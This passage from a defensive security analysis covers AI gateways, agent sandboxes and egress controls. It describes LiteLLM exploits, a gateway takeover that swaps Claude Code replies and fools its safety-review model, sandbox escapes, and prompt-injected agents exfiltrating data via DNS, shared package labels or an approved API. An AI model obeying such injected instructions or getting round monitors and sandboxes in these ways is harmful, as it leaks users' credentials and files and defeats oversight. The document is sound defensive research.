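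Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, recorded the first attempt to use the flaw at 04:24 UTC on 26 April, 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database, which automated alerts rely on. LiteLLM's maintainers had already published the warning on their project page on 20 April, so an attacker who watched that page had more than five days to prepare. Most defenders therefore had about 36 hours to react, but the attacker may have taken longer than that to turn the warning into an attack.

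The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When a lower-case table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's exact capitalization. Clark infers that the attacker either had read LiteLLM's source code or had help from a language model.

Clark describes attempts to exploit the flaw but no confirmed break-in, and he saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards. SC Media, however, reported that attackers had exploited it. On 8 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and set a three-day deadline for fixing it.

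A successful attacker's potential gain is less clear than the score implies. *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice about this flaw by Dholakia and Jaffer, says the impact depends on the gateway's configuration and network exposure, and on the database's permissions and contents. Clark does not discuss the encryption of the stored provider credentials. If an administrator had kept the decryption key outside the database, the attacker could not have used the provider keys by copying the credentials table alone, but might still have found virtual keys or conversation logs.

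### CVE-2026-42271 and what an ordinary key could do

LiteLLM can start a local MCP server as a program on its own machine, so the settings for such a server include a command to run. Two functions that let users test a server before saving it ran whatever command the settings contained. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the functions checked only that the sender had a valid key, not what role the sender had. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7.

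This flaw weakens the case for gateways more than the SQL injection does. The ticket agent gets a virtual key so that losing it should do little harm. Until LiteLLM fixed the flaw, anyone who had such a key and could reach the gateway could take over its machine and read the provider keys the gateway was supposed to protect.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 8 June. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that no details of the attacks were public. It also reports that the security company Horizon3.ai found that attackers did not need the virtual key if they combined the flaw with BadHost, a flaw in the web framework that LiteLLM uses. Nobody had confirmed that real attackers had done this.

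A company could have had the flaw without choosing LiteLLM, because Red Hat included LiteLLM in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI software. The official record lists Red Hat's fixes for three versions of the platform.

### From ordinary user to administrator

On 11 June Obsidian Security published a chain of three flaws that let an ordinary user take over the LiteLLM gateway. Users could create virtual keys and list the functions each key could use. The list was meant to restrict the key, but one of LiteLLM's checks treated it as permission, so a user could create a key that reached the administrators' functions. One of those functions let users edit any field in their own records, so a user could make themselves a full administrator. Another ran code that administrators had written, and its restrictions on that code were easy to escape.

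Obsidian Security traces all of these flaws to the assumption that an earlier step had already done the checking. Its own severity rating for the whole chain is 9.9, but it does not report that anyone used the chain in a real attack. It reported the flaws on 19 February. Within days, LiteLLM closed the direct route to running code, but it did not release the complete set of fixes until 25 April, in version 1.83.14.

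Even with every fix installed, a full administrator can run programs on the gateway's machine by registering a local MCP server. Obsidian Security calls this a trade-off, not a bug. A company should therefore give the administrator role only to people it would trust with the machine.

### Default keys on public gateways

Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) summarises the analysis that Wiz published on 9 September. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key given in LiteLLM's documentation. Of those 294, 191 required no authentication at all, and the other 103 required a key but accepted the default.

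Wiz did the scan in February, seven months before it published the analysis, so the share may have changed since, although Expert Insights writes that these gateways "still" accept the default key. The figures also don't show how many of the 294 held working provider keys and how many were abandoned experiments. They do show that some administrators never change a default, which a software update alone does not correct.

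Wiz also reported a flaw in LiteLLM's tool gateway, which could treat a token it did not recognise as one meant for another service and let the request through without identifying the sender. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) dates the public record to 8 July, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. LiteLLM had fixed it in April, ten weeks before Wiz saw attackers use it against decoy gateways on 7 July, so anyone who had updated by then was safe from this attack. In eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, Wiz describes attackers searching the running gateway's memory for its master key.

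Wiz also found a way for administrators to run unrestricted code, which appears to be the same weakness that Obsidian Security had reported in February. The two companies list it under different CVE numbers, so counting CVEs would overstate the number of separate flaws in LiteLLM.

### Altered answers

Someone who steals a provider's key can run up charges and may be able to read data stored in the account, but the theft doesn't change how the company's agents behave. An attacker who controls the gateway can also change what the agents do, because the harness can't independently verify that an answer came from the model. If the attacker replaces an answer with their own tool call, the harness handles it like any other tool call.

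Obsidian Security demonstrated an attack on Claude Code running in auto mode behind a LiteLLM gateway that the researchers had taken over. When the developer typed a one-word greeting, the gateway replaced Claude's reply with a harmful tool call. Claude Code sent the call to the model that reviews actions in auto mode for a safety check. That request also went through the gateway, so the researchers could change the information under review and make the action look permitted. Claude Code then ran the call on the developer's machine. The gateway removed traces of the attack from later requests, so Claude had no record of it.

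An attacker who controls the gateway can alter a model's answer after the model produces it, so training the model to resist injected instructions does not prevent this. A second model that checks the first does not help either if both send their traffic through the same gateway. Protection has to come from checks that the attacker's text cannot influence, such as a fixed rule in the harness, a sandbox's network restrictions or the limits of the credential.

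An attacker who controls a gateway can also misuse credentials that the gateway never held. The ticket agent's gateway stores only the model key, but the attacker could make it return one tool call that opens a private file and another that posts the file as a public reply. The harness would use the repository token for both. A break-in therefore puts every tool of every agent behind the gateway at risk, in addition to the credentials stored on it.

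Recovery is harder for the same reason. A company can replace stolen keys, but after a takeover of the gateway it also has to work out which actions its agents took based on false answers. The gateway's own logs are poor evidence because the attacker may have changed them. Logs kept by the harness, the code-hosting service and the model provider are more useful. For example, a tool call that appears in the harness's log but not in the provider's record of the model's answer would reveal that the answer had been altered.

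### Other gateways

Some of these problems, such as the default key and the particular missing checks, are specific to LiteLLM. But researchers have also examined LiteLLM unusually closely. It was a target at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks, and STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four chains of flaws in it. Obsidian Security chose it because it was popular, and Wiz used Claude Code to search its source code. A gateway with fewer published flaws may be better written, or fewer people may have examined it.

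The flaws are old kinds of mistake in web software. Obsidian Security had found similar ones in Langflow and Flowise, two tools for building AI applications, which suggests that new AI infrastructure often repeats them. But its researchers chose which products to examine, and three such products are not enough to establish how common these flaws are among gateways.

The best evidence about other products concerns routers, which are gateways run by outside operators who sell access to them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' study of 428 routers. Nine of them (2.1%) inserted malicious tool calls into the answers they relayed, and 18 (4.2%) abused credentials that passed through them. Two used adaptive evasion, which would make them harder to catch. The true numbers could be higher, since the study would have missed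 any router that behaved well during the test.

These rates do not apply to a company's own gateway. A router's operator may be the attacker, whereas in the LiteLLM cases an outsider had to break in. The study is still important because it found altered answers in services open to customers, while Obsidian Security only demonstrated that answers could be altered. The study is good evidence against sending an agent's traffic through an unknown reseller to save money.

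*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes guarding against untrustworthy operators by running the router in a protected area of the processor that the operator cannot look into. The hardware would give customers cryptographic proof of which program was running there. This would make it much harder for an operator to read or change traffic secretly. It would have done little about LiteLLM's own flaws, because the hardware would have correctly certified a program that contained them.

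A break-in at any model gateway that swaps credentials would have the same consequence as one at LiteLLM, because such a gateway also reads the traffic and can change it. The likelihood of a break-in at another company's gateway remains unknown.

### Rules for running a gateway

| Rule | Events it would have limited | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Put administration on a separate address with its own login | CVE-2026-42271 and Obsidian's chain | A flaw in the ordinary key check, such as CVE-2026-42208 |
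| Keep the gateway off the public internet | CVE-2026-42208, CVE-2026-59822 and the default keys | An attacker who controls an agent or account inside the network |
| Encrypt stored credentials and keep the decryption key elsewhere | CVE-2026-42208 | Code running on the gateway, which has to decrypt the credentials to use them |
| Use keys that expire quickly | The March packages and CVE-2026-42208 | An attacker who still controls the gateway and can collect new keys |
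| Fix the versions of dependencies and check them before updating | The March packages | Mistakes in the approved version |
| Replace the default master key during installation | The default keys in Wiz's scan | Any flaw that bypasses the key |

Separating the administrative functions would have helped most with the flaws that an attacker can exploit using an ordinary key. The ticket agent needs to call models, but it never needs to test an MCP server or edit a user's role. If those functions are at an address that agents cannot contact, a missing permission check does not give an agent's key any extra power. Obsidian Security adds that each function should still check the caller's rights, in case the separation fails.

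Clark considers it indefensible to expose an AI gateway directly to the internet. Moving it to an internal network would have kept strangers from trying the SQL injection or the default key. Injected instructions would still be a danger, because the ticket agent is already inside that network and reads what strangers write. If a malicious report leads the agent to run a command outside its sandbox, that command can reach the gateway as easily as the agent can.

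A stolen key is less useful to an attacker if it expires soon. After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their machines. Any that had already expired would have needed no urgent action. But many model providers' keys last until somebody revokes them, so a company may be able to shorten the life of only its virtual keys and cloud credentials.

A gateway's outbound connections are also easier to restrict than an agent's, because a gateway needs to reach only a few providers and tools. The address that received the stolen data in March would not have been among them.

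Keeping software on a fixed version can conflict with installing security updates. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on a version it had checked for malicious code, such as 1.82.6, or to move to a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 had none of the attackers' code, but it had two vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-42208 and CVE-2026-42271. An administrator who stayed on that version would have avoided the March theft but been open to the attacks that began in April.

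## Sandboxes

Sandboxes differ in what they restrict and which component enforces the restriction. The code inside the sandbox must not be able to control that component, or the code could switch the restriction off.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the manual for Claude Code's sandbox, explains that the harness's permission rules check a command's text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running program. Suppose the ticket agent asks to run a test that also opens the file with the repository token. A permission rule can check only the test command, but a sandbox that excludes the file blocks access to it regardless of the command's text.

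Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments). Anthropic warns that blocking a file for sandboxed commands does not block it for the file-reading tool. A company that wants one boundary around everything has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine.

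### Four kinds of sandbox

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If code in a sandbox can reach a flaw in the kernel of the host (the machine that runs the sandbox), it may be able to take over the whole machine. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host's kernel they expose.

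**Process rules** are restrictions that the host's operating system places on an ordinary program. Claude Code applies them with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool that restricts a program's view of the file system. The program still uses the host's kernel and usually runs under the same user account. Anthropic describes the slowdown as minimal. Some tools, including Docker, do not work inside the sandbox, so developers have to run them outside it.

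By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write only in the working folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, including the usual locations of cloud keys. They could also read the ticket agent's database password. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead, which matters on a server where nobody would see the warning.

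**A container** has its own file system, process list and network settings, but its programs still make their system calls to the host's kernel (the-gigi, 2026). Containers are popular partly because every developer on a team can have an identical one. They often share a folder with the host. Anthropic's *Development containers* describes a set-up in which Claude's commands run inside the container while its edits appear in the developer's own copy of the repository.

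**gVisor** runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between a container and the host's kernel. This second kernel handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host, so a flaw in a rarely used part of the host's kernel is harder to reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some programs do not run because gVisor does not implement every Linux function.

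**A virtual machine** (VM) behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. To reach the host, code that takes over the VM's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor or something the host shares with the VM. VMs use more memory than containers and take longer to start. Stripped-down versions called microVMs narrow the difference, and the-gigi puts their start-up times close to those of containers. Docker (2026) moved its sandboxes for coding agents to microVMs in January.

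| Kind | What enforces it | What it shares with the host | Cost | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The host's kernel | The kernel, installed programs and every file that the rules do not exclude | Very little | Little to install, but some tools fail |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and any shared folders | Little | Identical for a whole team, once someone has built it |
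| Container with gVisor | gVisor, backed by the host's kernel | A small part of the kernel's functions and any shared folders | Slower system calls | Some software does not run |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | The hardware, the hypervisor and any shared folders | Memory and start-up time | Runs almost any software, but a failed start stops everything inside |

Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, warns in its guide that these kinds of sandbox are not interchangeable. The table lists them roughly from the weakest boundary to the strongest, but it doesn't account for access that a company deliberately allows. For example, a VM that shares the user's home folder protects the files there less well than process rules that exclude the folder.

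The ticket agent's tests are a good case for a VM because the model writes the code just after reading a stranger's report, the code may download packages that other strangers wrote, and the server holds credentials. The company could create a VM for each report and delete it afterwards, since nobody is waiting for it to start. A developer who runs hundreds of short commands a day on a laptop might reasonably prefer process rules.

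### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of its main products. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's account of these sandboxes because companies rarely document theirs well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's own servers and keeps files only for the session. No user's computer is at risk, so most of the security work went into protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and isolating customers from each other. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the files on the user's computer.

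Claude Code would be of little use under those limits, because developers want it to work on their own files with their own tools. At first Anthropic let it read freely but required the user's approval for each write, command or network connection, reasoning that developers understand commands and can judge them. Within weeks users were approving requests with too little attention, so Anthropic added process rules and let commands inside the boundary run without approval.

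Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This is good evidence that most of what Claude Code does fits inside the sandbox's boundary, although the mix of work at Anthropic may be unusual. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic doesn't report that number.

The current manual correctly says that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", whereas the same announcement claimed that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". By default, sandboxed commands can read the keys that a developer uses to log in to other machines, so the keys are safe only as long as the network rules leave no way to send them out.

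Many of the office workers who use Claude Cowork could not tell a harmless command from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement, and chose a VM running on Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The user picks a folder to share with the VM. The folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked.

Cowork's agent loop used to run inside the VM. Anthropic saw this as an advantage because no component outside the VM could grant an exception to its restrictions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can lead it to run a command unrestricted. However, keeping the loop inside the VM meant that whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and Claude could not help find the fault. Anthropic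 therefore moved the loop out of the VM. It considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still confines the code that the agent runs.

Local MCP servers also moved out of the VM. They had been hard to audit there, and some needed a database or another program on the host. A malicious local server now runs like any other software on the employee's computer, so administrators have to decide which servers to allow.

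VMs also hide their contents from security staff. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to spot suspicious programs. This software can detect Cowork's VM only as a single process and cannot inspect what runs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. If an injected instruction made the agent alter every file in the shared folder, the security team might not learn which program in the VM had done it until they read the logs. A company that builds its own VMs, as the ticket agent's owner could, can install monitoring inside them, though code that takes over the VM could switch the monitoring off.

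### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Several attacks on sandboxed agents have succeeded even though the isolation technology worked as designed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything.

When a developer opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. A project can have its own settings file, which can define commands called hooks. Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking the question, so a developer who opened a stranger's code just to review it could trigger a command the stranger had written. Process rules did not prevent this, because hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

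The mistake was to assume that any file on the user's disk could be treated as the user's own. Anthropic fixed each case by not reading a project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet. TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* describes three flaws found by the security company Check Point, which may be the same ones. Attackers could use them to run code and steal API keys through malicious repositories. Anthropic patched all three before Check Point published them.

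The fix leaves the decision with the user, so a user who accepts without reading the settings will still run the stranger's hook. An unattended agent has no user to ask, so the ticket agent's owner would have to decide in advance that settings from outside contributions never take effect.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox load

A coding agent must be able to change project files, which other programs on the same computer then use. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers, who work for Pillar Security, reproduced each attack. In most of them, the agent obeyed every restriction and wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded.

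| Assumption that failed | Products | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files are data and cannot start programs | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | 4 | Cursor fixed its three; Google rated the fourth as hard to exploit |
| The list of forbidden operations is complete | Antigravity | 1 | Google rated it as hard to exploit |
| A command with a harmless name is harmless | Codex | 1 | OpenAI fixed it |
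| Confining the agent also confines the services it can contact | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | 1 | Fixed |

One of the Cursor findings involves an ordinary feature of Cursor's extension for the programming language Python. The extension runs outside the sandbox, and it starts the copy of Python in the project's folder to learn which version the project uses. The agent was allowed to change that copy, so it could choose what the extension ran. The feature is convenient for a human developer, who normally wrote the file and owns the computer that runs it. The Codex case that Meged reported involved the same mistake, except that a second instance of the agent, rather than an extension, loaded a file of instructions that the first instance had written.

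The finding that affected three products involved Docker, whose background service has wide access to the host. If the agent is allowed to send requests to that service, it can use the service to do things the sandbox forbids. Anthropic's manual gives the same warning about its own sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox also had a flaw of this type. According to CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), it failed to protect the project's settings file if the file did not exist yet. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and put a hook in it, which would run on the host with the user's full access when the next session began. The sandbox now blocks all writes to Claude Code's settings files.

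The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products while Google downgraded its two reports. Only three companies make the four products, so the count is slightly wrong, but Cohen and colleagues list every finding outside Antigravity as fixed. Google reasoned that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. This makes an attack harder, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories. Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that watches for other programs running agents' files. The vendors' patches are better evidence than Pillar's general conclusions, and none of this shows how often attackers use such routes.

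Fixing one file at a time does not remove the cause. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products forbid everything by default, ask for approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program, and run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. NVIDIA advises blocking writes outside the project folder, because the operating system runs some of the files there automatically. This is sound advice, but following it would not have stopped the Python extension from running a file that the agent was allowed to change.

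The ticket agent's company has a simpler option because nobody needs to keep the files from a test. The harness could copy out only the result and any error message, then delete the rest without opening it. The error message would still go into the model's context and could contain an injected instruction.

### A service that separate containers shared

ChatGPT runs code in containers that cannot contact the internet or each other. The containers sometimes need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, the commercial product JFrog Artifactory. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published an investigation in which Alexey Bukhteyev found that containers belonging to different accounts could exchange messages through this service.

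The service lets users attach labels to the packages it stores. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that each container had a credential for fetching packages that also let it change labels. One account's container could write text into a label, and another account's could read it. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers split longer data over several labels and reassembled it at the other end.

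Before an attacker could use the shared labels to read a victim's email, the victim's session had to receive an injected instruction to look for commands there. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a prompt that the victim pastes, a shared conversation, or a customised version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's visible question and, in the same turn, fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session.

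OpenAI had, in effect, assumed that containers with no direct connection could not communicate. The containers stayed separate, but two containers can exchange messages through anything that both can read and write. The Cline attack similarly used a shared cache to pass altered packages from one workflow to another. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service, which closed this route. A company that still needs such a service could issue read-only credentials or give each customer a separate copy. With read-only credentials, one container could not have left text for the other.

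### Standard and custom components

Anthropic concludes from its own incidents that the standard components held while the parts it had built around them failed. The standard components were hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which system calls a program can make. Anthropic attributes their reliability to skilled attackers having tested them for much longer than AI agents have existed. It cites among its evidence the project settings that Claude Code read too early and a network proxy it built that let data out through an approved destination. Anthropic had focused its review for claude.ai on the newer parts because it expected them to be weakest.

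Rapid7 lists a flaw in Cowork that fits this pattern and was not in the hypervisor. Before starting the VM, Cowork checked only that the file containing the VM's system was present and had the right version marker. An attacker who could already run code on the Mac could therefore alter the file, and Cowork would start the altered version.

Still, this is one company's record and covers only a handful of flaws. Researchers report mistakes in Claude Code to Anthropic but mistakes in the Linux kernel to the kernel's developers, so Anthropic's incident list would consist mostly of mistakes in its own code even if standard components failed just as often.

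A clear counterexample would be an attack that reached the host through a flaw in a standard component even though the company had set up everything else properly. An attack called SharedRoot came close in July 2026, about two months after Anthropic published its account. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control of Cowork's VM from the inside. They could then read and write files across the Mac, including cloud credentials, because the VM had a writable connection to the Mac's file system that was meant only for the VM's administrator account.

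SharedRoot needed both a standard component that failed and a custom arrangement that made the failure serious. The hypervisor again did not fail, but the Linux kernel, also a standard component, did, and Cowork was relying on it to keep the agent away from the host's files. Anthropic had written that the VM had access to nothing on the host beyond the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. It had also said that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would still work if an attacker had full control of the VM, but the limit on which files the agent could reach was evidently not one of those two.

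Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a direct fix, and the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. The Next Web says that people who still run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten its settings. TechRadar gives the kernel flaw a severity score of 7.8 and says that a fix came out in mid-June, so a VM with an up-to-date kernel should resist this version of the attack.

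Hypervisors have exploitable flaws too. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude helped the security firm find a way from a VM to its host through QEMU, a widely used program for running VMs. According to VPNCentral's *Researchers build first public macOS kernel exploit on Apple M5*, Calif also built an attack on the macOS kernel, which enforces Seatbelt's rules, with help from Claude Mythos Preview. Calif stressed that human expertise remained important, and neither case was an attack on an agent product. But if models make such flaws easier to find, a component's long record of resisting human attackers is a less reliable guide to its future security.

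The ChatGPT case does not fit this division. The package service was a standard product and the containers stayed isolated from each other, but the credential allowed more than fetching packages. Docker's background service also worked as designed when it carried out an agent's requests.

Anthropic's experience is a good reason to use an existing hypervisor instead of writing one, but it does not justify connecting a VM to files that the agent should never reach and relying on the VM's kernel to protect them. Either an updated kernel or a connection limited to the chosen folder would have stopped SharedRoot.

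## Rules on outgoing network traffic

A sandbox can keep code away from the rest of the machine and still let it send everything it reads to an outside server. Tuttle (2026) makes this point in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes. If the ticket agent's test installs a hostile package, the package can send out data without escaping the sandbox, as long as it has a network connection. Companies therefore also restrict outgoing traffic, which security staff call egress.

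### Refusing by default

A company can list either the destinations it forbids or the ones it permits. A list of forbidden destinations is weak because an attacker can register a new web address in minutes. With an allowlist, the sandbox blocks every destination the company has not named. Docker's *Default security posture* describes local sandboxes that by default block outgoing connections until a rule permits the destination.

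Other products, such as Vercel's sandboxes, can reach the whole public internet until the customer chooses a stricter policy, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. A default refusal can also fail because of a bug. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's sandboxing software did not properly enforce its network restriction if the policy named no allowed sites. An administrator who wanted to block all traffic might well have left the list empty and ended up with no protection. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16. A company can catch such bugs by trying to contact an unlisted site from inside the sandbox.

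The list of allowed destinations can also change during a job. Tuttle suggests allowing the package registry while trusted set-up runs and removing it before the generated code starts. This shortens the exposure, but some packages run their own code during installation, while the registry is still reachable.

### The Silent Egress experiment

For *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, four eBay researchers built an agent that automatically fetches any web page the user mentions and adds its title, description and text to the context. They put a made-up secret in the context and asked the agent to summarize a page that contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled. They tested only Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the small models in Rahman and Kim's study.

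The researchers varied the instruction's position on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted their server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless, so a company that checked only the replies would have missed nearly all of them.

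The attack succeeded in 77% of runs when the instruction asked for the secret in pieces, compared with 99% when it asked for the whole secret. However, the pieces are harder for a filter to recognise. The first request contained identifiable sensitive data in only 26% of runs, compared with 97% when the instruction asked for the whole secret. The paper gives a figure of 16% for the first three requests together, which must be a mistake, because they include the first request and the figure therefore can't be below 26%.

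The researchers then tested defences against one of the most successful versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 67% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% |
| Allowlist | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
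| Filter for random-looking text | 0% |

The allowlist result is the easiest to trust. The model tried to contact the attacker's server in every run, and the allowlist blocked every attempt because the server was not on it. But the researchers deliberately chose a server that no company would approve, so the test does not show what happens when an attacker uses an approved site. The filter for suspicious addresses also faced an easy test, since one of the words it blocked appeared in the researchers' example addresses for their own attack.

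The last two results are hard to interpret. With the word filter, the recorded attempts fell to 23%, and with the filter for random-looking text they fell to zero. A filter that checks a request after the model has written it should not affect how often the model tries. The researchers suggest that the model avoids such text when something is monitoring it, but in describing the filters they don't mention telling the model about them.

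They also made the attack easy on purpose, by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model minimal instructions. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate for current products. The comparison between warnings and the allowlist is more useful, because the allowlist works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

### What a proxy can read

Companies usually enforce an allowlist with a proxy, a program that all the sandbox's traffic has to pass through. The proxy can read the host name of an encrypted connection, such as api.example.com, because the sandboxed program sends that name unencrypted at the start of the connection. Vercel's firewall compares this name with the allowlist and forwards approved connections without decrypting them.

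A program inside the sandbox could give an approved domain name while connecting to an attacker's server. Modal, another company that rents out sandboxes, says in *Networking and security* that its proxy prevents this by looking up the name itself instead of using the IP address the sandbox supplies.

A program can still get around a list of approved sites when one provider serves many sites from the same machines. It can name an approved site in the unencrypted part of the connection and request a different one in the encrypted part. Vercel says that many providers reject such requests but that its own firewall does not block them by default. It recommends approving specific host names whose machines serve no other sites.

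The proxy has to decrypt a request to check all of it. It gets its own certificate authority, an issuer whose certificates the sandbox accepts as proof of a site's identity. The proxy can then stand in for the destination and read each request before passing it on. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority with its own private key for each sandbox, so stealing one key does not expose traffic from the other sandboxes.

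| What the proxy checks | What it can refuse | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric address | Any connection outside a permitted range | Different sites at the same address |
| Host name | Sites that are not on the list | Different accounts, functions and content at the same site |
| Whole request | Particular functions, accounts or credentials | Ordinary content and disguised data in a permitted request |

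A proxy that checks whole requests can read everything it decrypts, including passwords, which makes it another valuable target, like an AI gateway. The rules are also easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, for example, a rule that attaches a credential to one type of request still lets other types reach the approved site without the credential, unless the administrator adds a final rule that rejects them. The firewall also cannot apply these rules to Postgres, a common database, so it can only allow or block access to the database as a whole.

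### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a site, it normally looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). If no nearby server has the answer, the query goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner. Code in a sandbox can therefore send data to an attacker by looking up names that contain the data under a domain the attacker owns. A proxy that inspects only connections would miss this, because the code never has to connect to the attacker's site.

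The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code. The security company BeyondTrust found that a mode described as having "no network access" still allowed DNS lookups, which its researchers used to send commands into the sandbox and get data out. How much an attacker could steal depended on the cloud role the customer had given the service.

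BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025 and gave it a severity score of 7.5. Amazon replied that the lookups were intended. It told customers who need complete isolation to run the service inside a private network instead, and recommended a firewall for name lookups. A customer who reads "no network access" would not expect to need a second product to block lookups, though there may be good reasons to allow them.

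The remedy is to apply the allowlist to name lookups as well, as Docker and Vercel do. With Vercel's firewall, however, if a policy permits IP address ranges but no host names, the sandbox can look up any name, even if the permitted addresses are all inside the company's private network.

### A destination or everything it offers

If a proxy checks only which site the sandbox is connecting to, approving a site lets the sandbox use every function the site offers to anyone who can connect, though the administrator may have intended only to allow the connection. In the attack that Meged found, for example, permission to fetch pages from Hugging Face also made it possible to change the site's public download counts.

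Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could steal files from Claude Cowork through an approved destination. Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to work. In the attack, a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

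A check of destinations alone could not have caught this theft, because Cowork's normal requests went to the same host name. Blocking that host name would have disabled Cowork. The key distinguished the theft from normal requests, but it was inside the encrypted request.

Protecting Cowork's credentials would not have helped either, because the malicious file supplied a valid key for the attacker's own account.

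Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, which decrypts requests to Anthropic's service and accepts only those that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, rejecting even other valid keys. The proxy also blocks settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine (VM) because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. This is a good reason not to do the check on the servers, but a proxy on the user's computer just outside the VM could also identify Cowork's requests. Code that takes full control of Cowork's VM, as in the SharedRoot attack, could presumably tamper with a proxy inside it. Vercel runs its firewall on the host, out of reach of the sandboxed code.

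The case only weakly supports Anthropic's view that custom components are the ones that fail, because a well-tested standard proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the files through.

### Approved servers that contact others

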